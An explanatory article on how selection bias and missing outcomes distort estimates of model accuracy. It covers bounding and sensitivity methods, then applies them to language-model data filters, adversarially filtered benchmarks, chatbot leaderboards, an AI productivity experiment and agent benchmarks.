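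If analysts have labelled data from several hospitals, they can also use each hospital's data separately to estimate performance at the new hospital, then compare the estimates. If the estimates clearly disagree, an assumption has failed for at least one hospital, but the comparison doesn't show which one. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because doctors at every hospital may rely on the same unrecorded symptoms, which could bias all the estimates in a similar way.

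Testing a random sample of the new hospital's own patients avoids these assumptions. Even 50 patients would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish an error rate of 27% from one of 50%.

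## What can be concluded when the selection process is unknown?

Even when nobody knows why some outcomes are missing, the recorded outcomes set lower and upper bounds on a model's accuracy. Suppose 70% of cases have labels and the model is right for 90% of those. The labelled cases then contribute 63 percentage points (0.7 × 90%) to its overall accuracy. The unlabelled cases add nothing if the model is wrong for all of them and 30 points if it is right for all of them, so its overall accuracy lies between 63% and 93%.

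The economist Charles Manski analysed worst-case bounds of this kind in 1989. Unlike Heckman's selection model, these bounds assume nothing about the distribution of the unrecorded causes. The gap between them equals the share of cases without labels, so more data with the same share missing would not narrow it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the model that predicts illness for everyone with a normal examination, and health for everyone else, is right for 400 of the 520 tested people. Its accuracy over all 1,000 is between 40% and 88%, depending on how many of the 480 untested people it is right about. That range contains the true figure of 50%, whereas the previous section's methods were off by about 23 points. But a range this wide is too imprecise for most decisions. A hospital that needs 90% accuracy can reject the model, but one that needs 60% can't tell whether the model is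 accurate enough.

### Limiting the unrecorded causes

A sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming a limit on how strongly unrecorded causes affect inclusion. This limit, Λ, is the largest factor by which the odds of inclusion can differ between two cases with the same recorded inputs. If all cases in the 70% example have the same recorded inputs, the model's odds of being right for an unlabelled case are between 1/Λ and Λ times its odds for a labelled case.

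The odds of a correct prediction are 9 to 1 for labelled cases. If Λ is 2, the odds for unlabelled cases are between 4.5 to 1 and 18 to 1, so accuracy on those cases is between 82% and 95%.

| Limit Λ | Accuracy on unlabelled cases | Accuracy on all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (missing at random) | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 82% to 95% | 87.5% to 91.4% |
| 5 | 64% to 98% | 82.3% to 92.3% |
| 10 | 47% to 99% | 77.2% to 92.7% |
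| None (worst case) | 0% to 100% | 63% to 93% |

Readers cannot tell from the data which limit is right, so they have to judge whether the chosen one is plausible. The breakdown value, the limit at which a conclusion stops being certain, helps them judge this. Here, the accuracy could fall below 80% only if Λ were about 7 or more.

The effects of recorded variables on selection suggest how large the effect of an unrecorded one could be. Among the stroke patients described at the start, the odds of a lactate test were about 16 times higher for patients on a ventilator than for the rest. If a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient changed the odds by even a quarter of that factor, a limit of 2 would be too low. A fairer comparison would use the effect of ventilation after accounting for the other recorded variables, which is probably smaller. In the example of 1,000 people, illness multiplied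 the odds of testing by 36 among those with a normal examination.

The meaning of a limit also depends on what it applies to. Some methods limit how far a person's odds of being selected can depart from the average for people with the same inputs. If such a limit is 2, the odds for two people with the same inputs can differ by a factor of 4.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit the missing outcomes instead. They argue that it can be hard to reason about how unrecorded causes affected past decisions, especially when several people made them. A bank approves a loan, for example, but the applicant may decline it because another lender made a better offer. Their starting point is

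P(Y = 1 | X) = μ(X) + P(S = 0 | X) × δ(X),

where μ(X) is the outcome probability among labelled cases and δ(X) is how much higher it is among unlabelled cases with the same inputs. If δ is 0, the data are missing at random. If δ can take any possible value, the result is Manski's range. Analysts can also base the limits on a substitute outcome that they can observe for everyone, such as default on a credit card.

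Rambachan and colleagues applied this to 372,346 personal loan applications at an Australian bank, about a third of which led to a loan. They assumed that applicants without a loan were between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded inputs. A credit score trained on the borrowers had an AUC of 0.637 if Γ was 1. If Γ was 1.5, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705.

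The score also made larger errors for applicants with below-average incomes, and this conclusion held until Γ reached 1.69. That breakdown value is not high enough to be reassuring, because applicants whom the Spanish lender approved at random defaulted 1.7 times as often as those it accepted normally, although adjusting for recorded inputs would probably reduce this ratio.

If the excluded people left no records, analysts can assume limits on each person's probability of inclusion and calculate the range of estimates produced by all the weights within those limits. In *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019) note that this range is often implausibly wide. They narrow it by discarding weights that conflict with known facts, such as the survey's response rate or the population's average age. For a continuous outcome, assumptions about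 the shape of its distribution can also narrow the range. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) reports that assuming a normal distribution shortens it substantially, while weaker assumptions help less. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) derives bounds for treatment effects when an unrecorded cause affects both selection and the outcome.

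### Training for the worst case

Developers can use the same kind of limit in training. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, look for the model with the lowest loss in the worst population that the limit allows. They place no limit on the effect of recorded inputs, but require that

1/Γ ≤ P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1 | X) ≤ Γ.

Among cases with the same inputs, each outcome can then be between 1/Γ and Γ times as common in the target population as in the data. In the worst possible target population, the outcomes with the largest losses are Γ times as common as in the data, and the rest are 1/Γ times as common. If Γ is 2, the third of cases with the largest losses counts double and the rest count half.

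The cutoff between large and small losses depends on the inputs, so a second neural network, a(X), learns it while the first learns to predict the outcome. Together they minimise the average of

loss / Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) × a(X) + (Γ − 1/Γ) × max(loss − a(X), 0).

This protection can make predictions less accurate when selection was harmless. Suppose that 10% of labelled patients with certain inputs have a disease. With Γ at 2, the true risk for such patients could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. If the loss is the squared error, the method predicts 20%, because that prediction has the smallest worst-case loss. If selection was harmless, the true risk is 10%, half of what the method predicts.

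Sahoo and colleagues tested the method on 19,571 intensive-care patients. They resampled the training data so that inclusion depended on how long patients had stayed. As Γ increased from 2 to 16, the error in predicting length of stay rose on the biased data but fell on the original data. An alternative that limits the combined effect of recorded and unrecorded causes improved much less, because it gives extra weight to kinds of patients whose stays are hard for any model to predict. This does little to correct the predictions for other patients.

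They also trained models on 2021 responses to the US Household Pulse Survey, an online survey with a response rate of 2% to 10%, to predict a score for anxiety and depression. As the limit Γ increased, the models' errors on a telephone survey with a 44% response rate fell and then rose again. The telephone survey is an imperfect target, since most people did not answer it and the researchers had to convert its mental health question into the online survey's score. More importantly, they could tell that a limit was too high only because they had outcomes from the telephone survey, and a developer without such data has to guess which limit to use. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) uses the same limit to learn rules for deciding whom to treat, and has the same problem.

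### A bound based on partial knowledge

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, use what is known about the target population instead of choosing a limit. They divide the variables that affect selection into two sets. For the first set, U, individual values are available for the target population, such as age and income from a census sample. The second set, U*, is in the dataset, but the target source gives only the means and variances of these variables. It also gives the means and variances of all other candidate variables. Testing the model requires no individual inputs or outcomes from the target population.

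The method assumes that U and U* together explain selection, so inclusion is unrelated to the inputs and outcome once both are known. It also assumes overlap and a loss that is never negative. Then

target loss ≤ E[ w(U) × φ × loss | S = 1 ],

w(U) = P(U) / P(U | S = 1),

φ = (maximum over u* of P(X, Y | U, u*, S = 1)) / P(X, Y | U, S = 1).

The factor w is an ordinary importance weight for the variables in U, and the factor φ accounts for the other variables. For each combination of inputs and outcome, φ is the combination's frequency at the value of U* where it is most common, divided by its frequency in the whole dataset.

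Suppose that membership of the earlier groups A and B is the only variable in U*, and that each case is just a right or wrong prediction. The model is wrong for 5% of group A, 30% of group B and 7.5% of the dataset. For wrong predictions, φ is 30 / 7.5 = 4, so the bound is 30%, as if everyone belonged to group B. The true error rate is 17.5% if the groups are equally common. With only one such variable, its published mean would be enough to calculate the right weights. The bound is more useful when U* contains several variables and nobody knows how they combine in the target population. Since φ takes the worst value separately for each combination of inputs and outcome, the bound can exceed the error in any single group.

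Developers may not know which variables belong in U*. Liu and colleagues therefore fit a model of inclusion whose weights make the dataset match the target means and variances. They repeat this on 1,000 resampled datasets and keep the variables whose coefficients are clearly different from zero. The procedure scored 0.84 on synthetic data and 0.81 on All of Us, a large American health study, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missing a variable more than wrongly keeping one.

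The main tests used synthetic data and records from 255,612 All of Us participants. Liu and colleagues simulated selection on variables such as income, insurance and age. They trained models to predict health conditions and compared the bound with the true loss. In the nonlinear version, inclusion also depended on squares and products of the variables. The table shows how often each method's estimate was at least as high as the true loss, within a small tolerance.

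| Method | Synthetic, nonlinear | All of Us, nonlinear | Synthetic, linear | All of Us, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' bound | 90% | 97% | 89% | 91% |
| Weighting by U only | 29% | 82% | 31% | 54% |
| Raking | 50% | 79% | 63% | 67% |
| Entropy balancing | 50% | 74% | 63% | 80% |

The comparison favours the bound because the other methods estimate the loss itself, and a good estimate can be too low about half the time. In the nonlinear All of Us tests, the alternatives were too low by an average of only 0.01, while the bound was too high by 0.06. These figures are in log loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. The study also kept only tasks in which selection raised the loss by at least 0.03, so it does not show how often the bound would raise a false alarm about a model that transfers well. A developer who mainly fears overestimating a model may still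 prefer a loss figure that is usually too high.

To test the bound on real selection, Liu and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, as the biased dataset and All of Us as the target. The bound came close to the actual increase in loss for models of high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, and the alternatives did much worse. This is encouraging but covers only two tasks, and All of Us participants are themselves volunteers. For a third model, which predicted death in hospital, the bound also indicated a higher loss in the target population, but nobody could check this because All of Us did not record that outcome.

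The bound can be too low when the dataset is small, selection is strong or some characteristics are rare, because it then relies on combinations of variables with few or no cases. It can also be too low with continuous variables, because their distributions are hard to estimate. When the selection variables followed a normal distribution, the bound underestimated the loss about as much as the alternatives did.

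Liu and colleagues propose three checks:

- A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the estimated inclusion probabilities in the dataset and the target population. A large difference suggests poor overlap.
- The design effect is the number of cases divided by Kish's effective sample size. A cautious user might distrust weights with a design effect well above 10.
- A test of "propensity invariance" splits the dataset by estimated inclusion probability. It checks whether the selection variables predict the other variables equally well in every part. If they do not, they may fail to explain selection fully.

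A dataset can pass all three checks while an unrecorded cause of selection makes the bound wrong.

### Labelling a random sample

A more direct remedy is to draw a random sample from the target population and find out the outcomes. If a model is right for 170 of 200 random cases, its estimated accuracy is 85%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. Halving the margin would take 800 cases. The size of the population hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

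*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) gives an example in which researchers see three of six values, which average 0.1. All six values lie between 0 and 1, so the overall average must be between 0.05 and 0.55. The true average is 0.417. An analyst who assumed that the average of the unseen values was within 0.2 of the average of the seen ones would wrongly conclude that the overall average is at most 0.2. If the researchers had chosen the three values at random, they could have calculated in advance how likely such an assumption was to hold.

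Refusals bring back the original problem. Suppose that 20 of the 200 people refuse and the model is right for 153 of the other 180, which is again 85%. Before allowing for sampling error, its accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 76.5% (if it is wrong for all 20 who refused) to 86.5% (if it is right for all 20). With the telephone survey's response rate of 44%, this range would be 56 points wide. Money is therefore often better spent on persuading a few hundred people to take part than on inviting thousands more.

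Cost and ethics can also rule out a fully random sample. Liu and colleagues note that representative medical records can be too expensive to collect and may conflict with privacy rules. A lender can approve random applicants if it accepts the losses. Passing a tube into the hearts of randomly chosen healthy people would be unethical, so a hospital might instead use a safer test or follow patients for longer, though this could measure a somewhat different outcome.

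The sample can give people different chances of selection, as long as those chances are known. A hospital could examine more of the patients whom doctors rarely test, then weight each patient by the inverse of their chance of selection. If some patients cannot ethically be examined at all, worst-case bounds still apply to them. If these patients make up 10% of the population, they widen the range of possible accuracy by 10 percentage points.

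### Combining random and selected cases

Simply pooling a small random sample with a large biased dataset wastes the random cases. If a model is right on 92% of 10,000 cases in the biased dataset and 85% of 200 cases in the random sample, its accuracy on the pooled data is 91.9%.

A better method is a version of the doubly robust estimate in which the large dataset trains the loss regression ĥ(X) and the random sample corrects its errors. Because the researchers chose the random cases themselves, they know the right weights, so the estimate is right on average even if ĥ is badly wrong. A good ĥ makes the estimate more precise, but sometimes only slightly. With groups A and B equally common and 200 random cases, a perfect ĥ reduces the margin of error from 5.3 to 5.0 points, because group membership is a weak predictor of which individual predictions are wrong.

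The random sample can also improve training. Two hundred cases are usually too few to train a complex model, but a developer can use them to check whether a model trained on the large dataset predicts probabilities that are too high or too low overall, and to help choose between models trained with different values of Γ. Small differences between those models could be due to chance, and the developer would need further random cases to measure the chosen model's performance fairly.

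## How does selection affect language-model training text and benchmarks?

Nobody has agreed on which texts, questions or tasks a language-model dataset should represent. A hospital can list the patients it means to treat, but a language-model developer has no such list of users, who write in many dialects and ask for everything from poems to software repairs. Standardised mean differences and importance weights both compare a dataset with a target population, so neither is well defined without one.

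As the earlier example of groups A and B showed, the mix of test cases can decide which of two models looks better. If one model is stronger at programming and another at law, either can rank first depending on how much weight each subject gets. Which ranking is useful depends on what the reader needs the model for, and weighting can't determine that.

Selection misleads, whatever the target is, when it depends on the result that the benchmark is supposed to measure. This happens when a benchmark's makers keep questions because a certain model failed them, or when a developer publishes only the best of several noisy scores.

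### Which text do quality filters remove?

Developers collect billions of web pages and use automatic filters to discard spam, abuse and writing they consider poor. A common filter is a classifier trained to recognise reference texts such as Wikipedia, books and news reports. It keeps the pages that most resemble these texts, so the choice of reference texts determines which pages count as high quality.

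*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers, which it linked to local census data. School newspapers make a useful test because the type of publication stays the same while the writers' backgrounds vary. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), the filter favoured articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. *AboutMe* (2024) examined ten quality and English-language filters using website authors' descriptions of themselves. Some of these filters had the same design and differed only in their reference texts.

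In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a dialect classifier to estimate how much African American Language appears in 12 open collections of training text. Many African Americans use this variety of English, which has its own grammatical rules. The classifier labelled 0.18% of documents as African American Language in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages. These collections also differ in their sources, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

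C4 allows a cleaner comparison because it exists in two versions, with and without a filter that removes any page containing a word from a block list. The unfiltered version has about 395 million documents, of which the classifier labelled 447,032 as African American Language. The filtered version has about 365 million documents, of which 280,604 have that label. The filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled as African American Language.

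Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters on equal numbers of web documents labelled as African American Language and as White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language documents. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference text, so a formal reference text does not always disadvantage the dialect.

However, the dialect labels are unreliable. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 documents from C4. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents that the classifier labeled with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23.0% of those it labeled with at least 90% confidence. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The test of 16 filters used documents labeled with at least 80% confidence, so some filters may have been rejecting lists of names,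 which a developer would want to remove. The block-list comparison has the same weakness.

Developers keep filtering because it improves benchmark scores. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) trained German-language models for several passes on small, strictly filtered sets of text and for one pass on larger, less filtered sets. The small sets gave better results at every model size tested, and results were still improving after seven passes. This is evidence for filtering, but its value is disputed. The 2024 survey called the value of quality filters an open question and listed several large collections built without them.

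But benchmark scores can show a loss only if the benchmark contains the kind of language the filter removed. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks come from sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American Language. A filter that removed all of it would appear to do no harm. As with a random split, the same selection has shaped both the training data and the test.

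Deas and colleagues recommend choosing sources and filters that retain the dialect, but they did not train a model on reweighted text. The most filtered collections contain few documents to reweight. Only 15,907 of FineWeb-Edu's 1.8 billion documents have the label, so raising their share to 1% would mean counting each one more than 1,000 times. Many would also be poor examples of the dialect. The native speakers judged that 51% of the filtered C4 documents in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts imitating the dialect, and heavier weights would teach a model more of that imitation.

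### Questions kept because models failed them

Popular benchmarks become useless for comparing models once every model scores above 90%. A benchmark's makers can prevent this by testing each proposed question on current models and keeping only the ones they get wrong. This makes the benchmark hard, but it also biases it against the models used for filtering.

Suppose that two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and that 300 of these are the same questions:

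| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 300 | 200 |
| First model wrong | 200 | 300 |

The two models do equally well on the original questions. If the makers keep only the 500 questions that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 200 out of 500, or 40%.

The second model's score also depends on how much it resembles the first. If the two had shared 400 correct answers instead of 300, the second would have scored 20%. If their correct answers had been unrelated, they would have shared about 250, and the second would have scored about 50%. The filter therefore also lowers the scores of models that share the filtering model's weaknesses, such as a later version trained on similar data.

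*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build a set of difficult academic questions. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since a model can guess. About 70,000 attempts produced some 13,000 passing questions, which went to human reviewers. According to Scale Labs, the 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, which gave question writers a strong reason to keep trying.

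Models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some questions passed the filter because a model happened to fail once. If models always gave the same answer to the same question, the filtering models would have scored zero on every exact-answer question. In early 2025, o1 had the best score on the full benchmark, about 8%, and GPT-4o scored about 3%. Because of this variation, Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

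Being used for filtering seems to have lowered a model's score only a little on this exam. Grok 2, which was not used for filtering, scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o. In the 1,000-question example, an equally good outside model gained 40 points, but this exam's questions were so hard that most outside models of the time failed them too. The effect could still reverse the order of two models whose scores are a point or two apart.

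Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, and the filter concentrates them. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of them passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 16%. Reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but Phan and colleagues still report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. Disagreement does not prove that an answer is wrong, but if all the disputed answers were wrong, a perfect model would score only about 85%.

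Researchers who use the exam sometimes filter its questions again, this time removing the hardest ones. *FUSE* (2026) compares methods for picking the best of 50 answers to each question. No method can succeed if all 50 are wrong, so the study dropped those questions and kept 649. On these, an answer picked at random was right 52.1% of the time, and the study's own method raised this to 54.3%. The comparison between methods is fair, but neither figure is a score on the full exam. If a quarter of the original questions had been dropped, for example, 52.1% would correspond to 39% on the full set.

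Phan and colleagues did not reweight their questions, and could not have done so using the surviving questions alone. In the example, the 500 questions that the first model answered correctly had no chance of staying in the benchmark, so overlap fails and reweighting cannot account for them. Benchmark developers could avoid the problem by also keeping a random sample of the rejected questions, weighted to represent all the rejected questions. They could also filter with one group of models and compare only other models, although any that share the filtering models' weaknesses would still be at a disadvantage.

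### Who votes in chatbot rankings?

Chatbot Arena, a website run by the organisation LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which on the usual scale gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%.

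On sites that rank language models by visitors' votes, visitors choose whether to vote and what to ask. Meng's identity implies that even millions of votes do not remove the error if these visitors prefer different answers from other users. The voters are also anonymous, so nobody can weight their votes by age or education.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) ranked 28 models by having 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare them in conversations on topics of the participants' choice. They recruited similar numbers from each of 22 demographic groups and weighted the results to match census data. All three work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research.

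Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Weighting can change a ranking only where groups disagree, and age groups disagreed most. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, but chance should affect the ethnic and political comparisons too.

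The census weights correct for age, ethnicity and politics, but not for whatever leads someone to join a paid research panel. People who join may be more at ease with computers than others of the same age. Weights are also rare in this field because public preference datasets seldom record enough about the people who supplied the preferences. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes this lack of information, and uses panels drawn by lottery to make the preferences in training data more representative.

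### Publishing the best of several scores

Model developers can also select which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several unnamed versions of a model and publish a score only for the one they released. The researchers counted 27 such versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies.

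Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several is too high on average. If a company tests several equally good versions of a model and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will exceed the true one by an average of about 6 points with two versions, 15 with ten and 20 with 27. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between.

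LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can benefit from noise if it can discard the lower score. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had complained that LMArena's first reply ignored this point.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated versions whose true quality varied, and reported a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that both figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumed, and estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 versions with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for 50 identical versions, each with 3,000 votes against equal opponents and no ties, gives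 about 14 points, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable if the gain comes from luck alone.

If the company tests versions that really differ and releases the one voters liked best, much of its lead is real, at least for those voters. But it may have fitted the model to one self-selected audience. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of training data that came from the site from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests similar to the site's, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. A language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

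Reweighting does not help correct scores that are high by luck, but new votes do, because the choice of version does not affect them. LMArena says that the bias therefore disappears quickly. If a company tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena plans to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. The speed depends on whether the published score still includes the old votes. If a version had 3,000 votes during testing and gets 2,000 more, and all of them count, the old votes still make up 60% of the total and a bias of 11 points shrinks only to about 7. A score based on the new votes alone would not have this bias. Singh and colleagues would instead forbid companies to withdraw any score.

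The site also chooses which models to show. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of votes, while no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Unequal exposure mainly makes some scores less precise, but it can also bias them if visitors' requests change over time, because a retired model keeps the score it earned on older requests against older opponents.

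### Developers who would not work without AI

Selection can distort a randomised experiment too. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. The programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

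Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR calls these results unreliable, mainly because of which programmers took part and which tasks they submitted.

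More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the experiment. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take equally long without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 23%. If the programmer withholds 30 of those 40 from the experiment, the average saving on the remaining 70 tasks is 11%. The experiment would measure that 11% correctly, and testing more tasks chosen in the same way would still give a result near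 11%.

Some programmers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If they tended to give up on the slowest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was, which, like the withheld tasks, would make AI look less useful. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, and that programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. Other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. People who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and some produced work of a different quality with AI.

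An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing tasks and programmers, which raised the estimated speedup from about 6% to about 20%. The adjustment deliberately used values that favour a large speedup, and nobody has measured the effect of AI on the tasks that programmers withheld. The 20% figure therefore illustrates how much selection could matter under one set of assumptions and should not be read as a corrected result.

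METR is considering several new study designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the restriction. Giving everyone a fixed list of tasks would stop them from withholding any, but the tasks might not resemble their usual work. Assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce selection bias among tasks, but METR expects even more people would refuse to take part.

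### Tasks that are easy to grade

Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, tend to contain tasks that a program can grade. Software tasks are convenient because benchmark makers can run tests on the resulting code. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, with US employment. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations and skills in a government database, and human checkers agreed with about 90% of the matches.

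Computing and mathematical occupations dominated the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of US jobs. This comparison somewhat overstates the imbalance, because many other jobs involve little work that software could do. But management and law consist mostly of computer work (88% and 70% of their tasks), and they made up only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, since developers favour tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results, though the counts alone can't establish that this is the cause.

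Wang and colleagues did not reweight the benchmarks to match employment. Doing so is possible, but the result would be imprecise because only about 58 of the 19,179 examples (0.3%) are legal ones. Employment is also a debatable target. A company that buys an agent cares how well it does that company's work, and people may use agents mainly for jobs that agents already do well.

Benchmarks can also be compared with records of what users ask for. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared 14,603 recorded requests to coding agents from June and July 2026 with SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of repairs to existing software. SWE-bench concentrates on programming and fixing bugs, while the real requests covered a broader range of work. Reweighting a benchmark's tasks cannot make up for kinds of work that it does not contain. If a benchmark covered only half of what users ask for,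 an agent that succeeded on 80% of that half could have an overall success rate anywhere from 40% to 90%.

Shi and colleagues instead built a new benchmark from 129 real requests, selected so that their mix resembles actual use. Choosing tasks this way serves the same purpose as reweighting results afterwards. For each request, they reconstructed the user's files and software from the session record, then had a language model grade the agents' work against criteria developed with human experts. The benchmark can therefore include tasks without ready-made tests, but any errors the grader makes affect the scores. Easy requests may still be scarcer than in real use, because the team favoured requests that help to tell agents apart.

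Usage differs between groups of users. For *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 sessions from programmers using tools from the software company JetBrains. They studied one third of the sessions, those in which the user sent at least three messages. The programmers planned, asked questions about the code, reviewed it and restructured it, often switching between these activities within a session. Three public collections of long sessions showed markedly different patterns, so Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single mix of activities is realistic for everyone and that benchmark developers should state the use each benchmark is meant for.

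One proposed method adapts existing benchmarks to a chosen use. It keeps the original tasks and tests but splits the instructions over several messages and adds questions about the code that have checkable answers. The interaction then resembles real sessions more closely, although the repairs still come from the original benchmark.

Even benchmarks of the same type are not interchangeable. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) examined 2,487 Python tasks from five collections and found differences between every pair of collections. It advises teams to compare a benchmark's tasks with changes they have recently completed. A team can find these changes in its own records, and they give it a definite target population, which a general benchmark lacks.

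Selection can also operate within a task, when the tests check only part of the work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, 2026) examined three benchmarks of office and software work and found that all three graded less than the tasks required. In one of them, APEX-SWE, an agent could alter established content from the source data and still pass every test in 13 of the 25 public tasks that involve connecting software systems. Reweighting the 25 tasks would not reveal this damage, because no test checks for it.
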